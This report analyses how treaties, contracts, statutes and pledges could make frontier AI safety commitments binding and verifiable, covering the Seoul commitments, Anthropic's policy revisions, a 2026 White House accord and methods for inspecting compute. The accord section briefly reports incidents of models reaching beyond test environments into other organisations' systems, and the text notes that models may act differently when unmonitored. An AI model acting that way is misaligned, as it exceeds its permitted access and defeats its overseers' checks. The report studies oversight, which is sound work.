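# Legal Forms That Can Make AI Safety Commitments Verifiable and Binding

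## What makes a safety commitment binding and what makes it verifiable

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by AI companies and governments about how they will test, secure and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most so far are voluntary company pledges, but the same promises could also be put in a treaty, a contract, a statute or the rules of an association. The legal form largely determines whether anyone outside a company can find out that it has broken a promise, and whether it then faces consequences.

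At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the best-known pledge, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to it, and more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, calls promises of this type if-then commitments, because the company promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out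 that further tests would show a model over a threshold.

The full text, reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA (2024), gives outsiders no right to run tests or demand documents to check whether a signatory has released a model above its own threshold. The company sets the threshold and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below it. It should provide some public transparency, except where that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. It should also share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models.

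No one could punish the release under the commitments themselves, either. They are expressly voluntary, they provide for no court or regulator, and a company may change its approach so long as it publishes its reasons. A company that misled customers or investors might still face legal action under ordinary law, but for the deception, not the release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the accountability of frontier developers' pledges as failing for much the same reasons, because the companies report on themselves, answer to no forum and revise their promises alone.

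### Two separate properties

A commitment is binding when it creates a legal duty whose breach has legal consequences. It is verifiable when someone other than the party that made it can check whether it is being kept, with enough confidence to act on the result. The strongest agreements have both properties, but either can exist alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds its member states and sends international inspectors into their chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention is equally binding but has no inspectorate. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal lacked the legal force of a treaty, but inspectors closely monitored Iran's nuclear sites under it. The Seoul commitments are neither binding nor verifiable.

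Scholars of international relations have a standard yardstick for the first property. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break the legal strength of an arrangement into three dimensions:

- Obligation: the parties owe a legal duty, so that the general rules and procedures of law apply to what they do.
- Precision: the rules define without ambiguity the conduct they require, authorise or forbid.
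- Delegation: third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A national statute, such as one capping emissions of a pollutant, is the standard example of hard law and scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

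The Seoul commitments sit near the bottom of the obligation scale, where Abbott and colleagues put instruments whose parties expressly deny any intent to be legally bound. They also delegate no authority to a third party. The lowest grade of precision is a rule so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies with it. At that point, whether a commitment binds and whether it can be verified become the same question, because no inspector can check a promise without a testable meaning. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, but each company sets its own.

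Vagueness matters less when courts or agencies have strong authority to interpret and apply a rule. The US Sherman Act forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase on which courts have built a detailed body of law. Few international regimes have courts or agencies that strong, so the parties usually interpret vague norms themselves and can do so in their own favour. A duty to keep a model's risk "acceptable" could therefore work in a statute enforced by a regulator and courts, but in a pledge the company decides what "acceptable" means.

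The scheme deliberately leaves out whether anyone obeys the rules it measures. Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope make a broader objection in a reply in Simmons and Steinberg (2007), *International Law and International Relations*. They call the definition too narrow because law also draws its force from legitimacy, custom and its fit with what people already do. They have a point, particularly about professional and industry bodies, whose members sometimes follow rules that no court would enforce. But legitimacy is hard to write into an agreement, whereas negotiators can choose how much obligation, precision and delegation to include.

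### Why parties choose weak forms

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains why states often make soft promises even when hard law is available. In Lipson's account, a treaty makes a promise more credible mainly by publicly staking the state's reputation on it, because states have no strong court above them. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge, escape the politics of ratification, settle something quickly and quietly, or stay free to modify or abandon the deal.

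Formal treaties can take much longer to conclude than informal agreements. The 1963 test ban took eight years, and SALT II, the second US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, took seven and still failed to win ratification in the US Senate. Easy exit matters most where the parties cannot foresee who will gain. Lipson argues that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, keeps its production quotas informal so that it can adjust them as the market changes, even though they are central to its members' economies. States also use informal agreements for other important matters, such as ending the Cuban missile crisis.

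The same reasoning fits Seoul rather well, since the text gives the evolving state of the science as the reason companies' approaches may change. The reasoning also suggests why a detailed AI treaty would be harder to write than an arms treaty. Lipson attributes the success of formal arms control partly to the years it takes to build and deploy a new weapon, and partly to surveillance that let each superpower watch the other's programmes. New AI models arrive within months, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

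Lipson's argument gives a reason not to rely on treaties alone. A party values its reputation only if it cares about future dealings. When war or economic crisis is near, the immediate gain from breaking a promise grows and the later damage to its reputation matters less, so formal alliances are weakest when they are needed most. A state or company that believed it was about to win a decisive race would face similar incentives.

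### Whom each form binds, and how a party leaves

The forms in which a safety commitment could appear differ first in whom they bind and in how easily a party can walk away.

| Legal form | What it is | Whom it binds | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law, sometimes with a treaty body: an organisation that the treaty creates or empowers to carry it out or supervise it | States | Under its withdrawal clause, usually after notice |
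| Memorandum of understanding | A written arrangement that its parties usually intend not to be legally binding | Usually nobody, in law | By ceasing to follow it |
| Multistakeholder body | An organisation or forum in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in governing | Nobody, unless participants sign contracts with it | By ceasing to take part, or by ending the contract |
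| Industry consortium | An association of companies that sets rules or shares information among its members | Members, as far as the membership agreement goes | By resigning |
| Contract | An agreement that a national court will enforce | The parties that sign it | On its own terms, or by paying damages |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Everyone within its jurisdiction | By winning its repeal, or by moving out of its reach |

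Whether an agreement is binding depends on the parties' intention, not its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists memoranda of understanding as a less formal kind of binding instrument, but many agencies sign them to avoid legal duties. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a full treaty despite its name. For significant agreements between states, Abbott and colleagues note, lawyers presume an intention to be bound unless the parties indicate otherwise. Legal forms can also be combined. For example, the World Bank's environmental policies become binding on a borrower once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement.

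Companies do most frontier AI work, but a treaty under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) reaches them only through the states that sign it. The Convention covers agreements between states and has no rule for companies. Article 26 obliges the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations even for another state without that state's consent.

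If two governments agree to allow no very large training run on their territory without inspection, and a company secretly starts one, the company's government is in breach because the treaty binds only the governments. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars that government from pleading that its own law gave it no power over the company. It therefore needs a statute that binds the company and gives inspectors access. Even where a constitution makes certain treaties directly part of national law, the company is bound through national law. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes in its survey of regimes for controlling AI chips that a national regulator has legal authority over domestic firms and limited reach beyond the border.

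Treaties are easier to leave than they may seem. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that withdrawal clauses are pervasive. Most arms control agreements repeat one from the 1963 test ban, which lets a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice. Under Article 60, a serious breach by one party entitles the others to suspend or end the treaty. This is an awkward remedy for an agreement on restraint, because one party's cheating can release everyone from their obligations.

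### Three powers

An outsider who wants to hold a party to a promise needs some mix of three powers. Inspection means directly examining sites, records, hardware or models. Compelled disclosure means requiring the party to hand over information, with a penalty for refusing or giving false information. Sanction means penalizing a breach, for example with a fine, the loss of a market, suspension or expulsion.

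Disclosure and inspection work best together. Disclosure is cheap and can cover everything a company does, but it starts from the company's own account. Inspection is expensive and covers only what the inspectors have time to see, but it can show that the account is false. In arms control, the standard procedure is for a state to declare its relevant activities and for inspectors to then check the declaration.

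One body need not hold all three powers. Sanctions in international law are mostly decentralised. The injured state retaliates within legal limits, for instance by withdrawing equivalent trade concessions under World Trade Organization rules. International agencies can also deny a violator loans, technical help or participation. A treaty body's inspection reports can therefore matter even if it cannot punish violators, as long as others are willing to act on them.

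### When breach does not pay

A simple inequality shows how the powers fit together. It comes from the economics of law enforcement, which Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, founded. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the basic version: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. Let *G* be what a party gains by breaking its promise, *p* the probability that others detect the breach and penalise it, and *S* the size of the penalty. Breach brings in *G* and costs *pS* on average, so it does not pay when

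*pS* > *G*.

Inspection and compelled disclosure raise *p*. The power to sanction supplies *S*.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model above its risk threshold a few months ahead of its rivals. If the penalty is $500 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $150 million, which exceeds the gain. If removing inspectors cuts the chance of detection to 1%, the expected penalty drops to $5 million, and only a penalty above $10 billion would deter the release. Few legislatures would enact a penalty that large, and many companies could not pay it.

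Capping the penalty weakens deterrence in a different way. If the law limits the fine to $200 million, the fine deters the release only if detection is more likely than not. If the limit is $50 million, the release is profitable even when detection is certain, and the developer can treat the fine as a business expense.

Taking back the gain from a violation can make up for a low cap on fines. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a study of dishonest reporting in supply chains, separates the case in which the cheat keeps the profit from the case in which detection reverses it. In the second case the condition becomes *pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*, and in the example a $50 million fine is enough once the chance of detection passes two thirds. A power to order a model off the market can therefore do more than a larger fine. Taking back the gain helps little when detection is rare. At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty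 needed falls only from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. Some gains also can't be taken back, such as a lead over rivals or model weights that anyone can already download. The study treats the stricter condition, in which the cheat keeps the gain, as the safer basis for design, and that seems right for AI too.

Whether detection or punishment is the weak point depends on the size of *G*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar calculation on India's data protection law, with illustrative figures of 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance pays once the joint probability of a breach and its punishment exceeds about 3%, so the study concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the fine. That conclusion depends on the low cost of compliance in the example.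 For a frontier developer, complying may mean delaying a release in the middle of a race, and then the fine can be too small as well.

Agreements between states are enforced by the other side's response to a violation rather than by fines, and that response has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.74 months. In the model's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The figures come from an assumed scenario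 and have no value as forecasts. The useful result is that a fixed level of inspection deters less and less as hardware improves.

The inequality omits reputation and repeated dealings. Reputation adds to the penalty only if others learn of the breach, so it too depends on detection. Repeated dealings let partners withhold future cooperation, and they make a repeat offender more likely to be caught. Stigler notes that if each offence carries a probability *p* of detection, the chance of at least one detection in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% per offence, that chance reaches 65% after ten offences, but a single reckless release would carry only the 10% risk.

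Stigler observes that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between obeying and offending. If inspectors wrongly penalise honest parties with probability *q*, the condition for deterrence tightens to (*p* − *q*)*S* > *G*. In the first version of the example, with a 30% chance of detection and a $500 million penalty, a 10% false-alarm rate lowers the left side to $100 million, and the release no longer loses money. This is a serious problem for AI because tests for dangerous capabilities are uncertain.

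The formula also assumes that breaches are calculated, but many may not be. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue, in an essay that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, that states often depart from treaties without weighing the advantages, and that other parties often accept their reasons. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply in the same volume that compliance looks good largely because states write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway, and that enforcement matters in the harder cases. Their warning applies equally to company pledges, since a record of kept promises may only reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

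## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: the commitments that the Biden White House collected in 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. None has inspectors or penalties, so outsiders judge the companies mostly by what they choose to publish. On that evidence, the largest developers have done much of what they promised, but many other signatories have shown little sign of doing so. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe, which was the most demanding promise any company had made.

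### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

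The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company just behind the leader could have released a new model without having to run any of the promised tests. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The commitments also came with no test for whether a company had kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) created one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what 16 companies had themselves published up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

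The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points on that commitment, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

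The 53% figure measures disclosure, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. Some of the signatories largely do not develop models and had few weights to guard. Scores could also be too high, because a company could earn a point with its own blog post, even if no outsider had checked that the post was true.

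The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since the leading developers may already have been doing most of these things. Wang and colleagues propose a partial remedy that would take little effort. Each company would publish a report six months after signing, describing what it did for each commitment and what it would not have done otherwise.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

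The easiest of the Seoul commitments to verify was the promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had kept the promise less clearly, since IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. These eight companies seem to have faced no consequences beyond being named on METR's list.

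METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven contained a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that step, a test can make a dangerous model look safe. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

METR recorded whether each element was present. Another team of researchers graded the quality of the elements, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management. But a company that copied the best existing practice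 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so it is hard to argue that companies could not have done better.

The more serious finding is that many of the commitments were worded so vaguely that a reader could not predict what the company would do in a given case, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

### How Anthropic loosened its own policy

A company can change its own voluntary commitments. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every version. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a document. That version set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

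The early revisions were small. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to its stricter ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the company had to guard against. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it narrowed the requirement in the same month that the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

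Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause. It also moved protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers from its own promises to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in place and added a Risk Report every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

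Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone, since the think tank RAND judged the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

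Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. The same incentive will arise wherever a company decides for itself whether it has triggered an expensive obligation.

Many outsiders who follow the company closely see this as a broken promise, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, and point out that the pause was always conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one it would not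 follow. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firm. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without becoming more transparent in return.

The inequality from the previous section explains the outcome fairly well. The only penalty for breaking the promise was damage to Anthropic's reputation, while the gain from dropping it, a place among the leading AI developers, grew every year. Anthropic also changed the policy openly and before it had to act on the pause commitment, which probably damaged its reputation less than a breach would have. An open change is far better than a secret violation, but the result is much the same for a government or rival that had relied on the promise.

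Later changes have been mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one roadmap goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. The commitment to pause that Anthropic had given up nine months earlier also covered development. The new pause is voluntary, and the company can resume releases whenever it likes.

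### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest voluntary commitments, in the "Super Intelligence" safety accord, followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The White House now names SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, are not among the signatories.

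Under the Accord, the signatories should set up four layers of control, but it gave no dates for them. The companies agreed on dates at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The companies set the standards themselves |
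| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is of the people it checks |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the audit covers, when it must finish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it does not |

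The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing the Accord has to a supervisor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. It adopted its charter on 15 October with 120 days to work, until about mid-February 2027, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

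No announced penalty backs that warning. When the companies signed, Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord is still voluntary despite the December dates. A company that has hired nobody by January 1 will face awkward questions from journalists and perhaps from the task force, but no fine.

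The Accord adds an auditor, which the Seoul commitments lacked, but has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too risky. If the auditor finds that a model's controls do not work, the company should fix them, but nothing in the four layers requires it to withhold the model until it does.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. Because there is no common standard, the company and the auditor also decide what the audit covers. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires disclosing them to the government or the public.

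An auditor in that position has a reason to be gentle, since a harsh report may lose it the client. It can accept a narrow scope, test what it has agreed to test, and issue a clean, accurate report that leaves out the largest risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes this case and that of a firm that assesses controls it helped design. She points out that two developers could both fulfil the Accord through audits of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake limited findings for a general endorsement.

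Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits. Rules on who may audit would benefit her business, particularly if they favoured accredited firms over the research groups that now do much of the testing of frontier models. Anyone can still confirm her claim that the Accord does not define an auditor's qualifications or independence, because the Accord is short. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. She wants auditors to disclose commercial ties, use defined criteria, submit to outside quality review and, where appropriate, hold accreditation. All of these would help, but the company could still choose and pay the auditor.

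Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, and this practice relies on professional standards that took decades to develop. AI has no comparable auditing profession yet. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic defended the narrow scope of outside review in its February policy by arguing that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Ten months later, six companies each need an auditor by the end of the year.

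One way to loosen the tie between auditors and AI companies is to stop management from choosing the auditors. Anthropic's trustees now approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports, and the company has said that those reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and will see the report with few or no redactions. But its policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances, and the trustees are still part of the company's governance. A regulator, or a fund to which all the companies contributed, could loosen the tie further by assigning the auditors, but the Accord creates neither.

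### The case for voluntary pledges

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Defenders of voluntary pledges can answer that, for now, the alternative is often nothing. The Accord's first deadline came about three months after signing, while Congress remained at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, which suggests that a detailed statute could also become outdated quickly.

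Pledges are also easier to correct than laws. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and a law that fixed the thresholds of 2023 would have made some bad ones binding. Wang and colleagues, though critical of voluntary measures, grant that they let companies try out different methods, work toward goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But a company can use the same freedom to fix a bad threshold or to drop one that is expensive to meet. A requirement to announce changes in advance, with reasons and an outside opinion, would keep most of the flexibility while making it harder to drop a threshold just to save money.

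The best argument for voluntary pledges is that they can grow into law. Frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, a legal duty modelled on the earlier voluntary practice. Some companies say they want more legislation. In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*), and in November its chief executive set out principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

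Pledges can also hinder legislation. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but at the federal level it has not. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures.

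A law based on voluntary pledges can have the same gaps as the pledges. SB 53, for example, lets each developer define its own thresholds. Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company can revise it again.

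## What an inspector of frontier AI could check

Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors, who will have to decide what to check. Some safety promises concern things an inspector can count, such as chips, data centres and training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). Others concern records, such as activity logs, test results and evidence that security controls work. The hardest promises to check concern what a model can do and how it will behave when it detects no monitoring.

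A limit on training compute is the easiest of these promises to check, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a company cannot easily hide either. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI training that relies on compute thresholds. They prefer thresholds to tests for dangerous capabilities because a compute limit applies before a dangerous model exists, while tests can miss failures that nobody foresaw. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, because training methods keep improving and the best model that fits under a fixed limit becomes more capable over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute.

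The company under inspection usually wrote its own records, so an inspector can learn more from records that someone else keeps for other reasons. Cloud companies, for example, already log each customer's chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates these logs as usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns. The paper also found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them.

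### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how one government could check another's AI projects even if the other were determined to cheat. They limit themselves to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which covers frontier training and mass deployment but leaves small users alone. Organisations that own or use that much computing power would declare their chips and what they did with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

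- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work complies with the rules, for example because the model passed a required test.
- The declared chips did no other large job on the side.
- There are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

Anyone who cheats will choose whichever of these checks is easiest to evade, so the whole system's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest check. This chance is the *p* to use in the inequality *pS* > *G*. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

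On-chip verification uses security features inside AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of what the chip does. Confidential Computing lets several parties feed encrypted data to an agreed program on an agreed machine and receive only the result. This layer gives the clearest view of a chip's work, but it needs very secure chips and a supplier that both sides trust, since a hidden backdoor could defeat it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions, so states might have to replace many existing chips.

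Network taps are devices placed on the connections between chips to intercept the data the chips constantly exchange during a training run. An inspector could compare this traffic with what the declared work should produce. Both sides would need to vet the taps, and the analysis would need a small computing cluster that both could physically secure. Some versions would work with existing chips, though the strongest need redesigned hardware around those chips. Researchers have not yet found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

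Analog sensors, such as power meters, measure how hard the chips are working without reading any of their data. Inspectors would also re-run samples of the declared jobs on a trusted cluster, then check that all the declared jobs add up to the total computation implied by the sensor readings. This layer can also work with existing chips, but someone might prepare fake code or data that passes the re-run, and a small undeclared job could go unnoticed within the sensors' margin of error.

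Whistleblower programmes rely on the large number of people that a frontier project employs. Employees need a confidential channel to the inspectors and protection against retaliation, including by their own government. The programmes are simple and states could set them up soon, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. They suit security promises particularly well because most employees will know whether the rules affect their daily work, while a written policy proves little about whether engineers follow it.

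Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Interviews have precedents and need little preparation, but they work only if some of those involved cannot lie convincingly. Better lie detection would help, although governments could easily abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can use informants, hacking and intercepted communications to find violations without the other side's permission. Their findings are harder to use in an agreement because third parties cannot easily verify them. An agency that reveals how it learned of a secret data centre may also lose its source.

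If three layers failed independently and each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 66% chance of catching it. The real figure would be lower, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues conclude that the staff-based layers could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a violator could probably get around the hardware layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

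### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative. It finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and hardware that blocks forbidden uses.

The mechanisms available now are coarser. A facility's electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but climate simulations also draw a lot of power, and no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the work.

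There are three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest uses the performance counters already on chips such as Nvidia's H100, but engineers built these for debugging, and a cheat could probably tamper with them through the chip's firmware. The second spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each of which must authorise further computation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The third puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure and may slow the chip.

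Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work started now, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in the meantime, and the plan depends on having only a few manufacturers to persuade. The study recommends settling for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, the standard that nuclear inspectors work to, rather than waiting for tamper-proof hardware. That seems sensible, since a broken seal is already grounds for an investigation.

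### Testing a declared training run

Suppose a company declares that it trained one model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Assume, in round numbers, that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, that the company achieved 40% of that speed on average, and that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the declared total is

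100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is about 35 times the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

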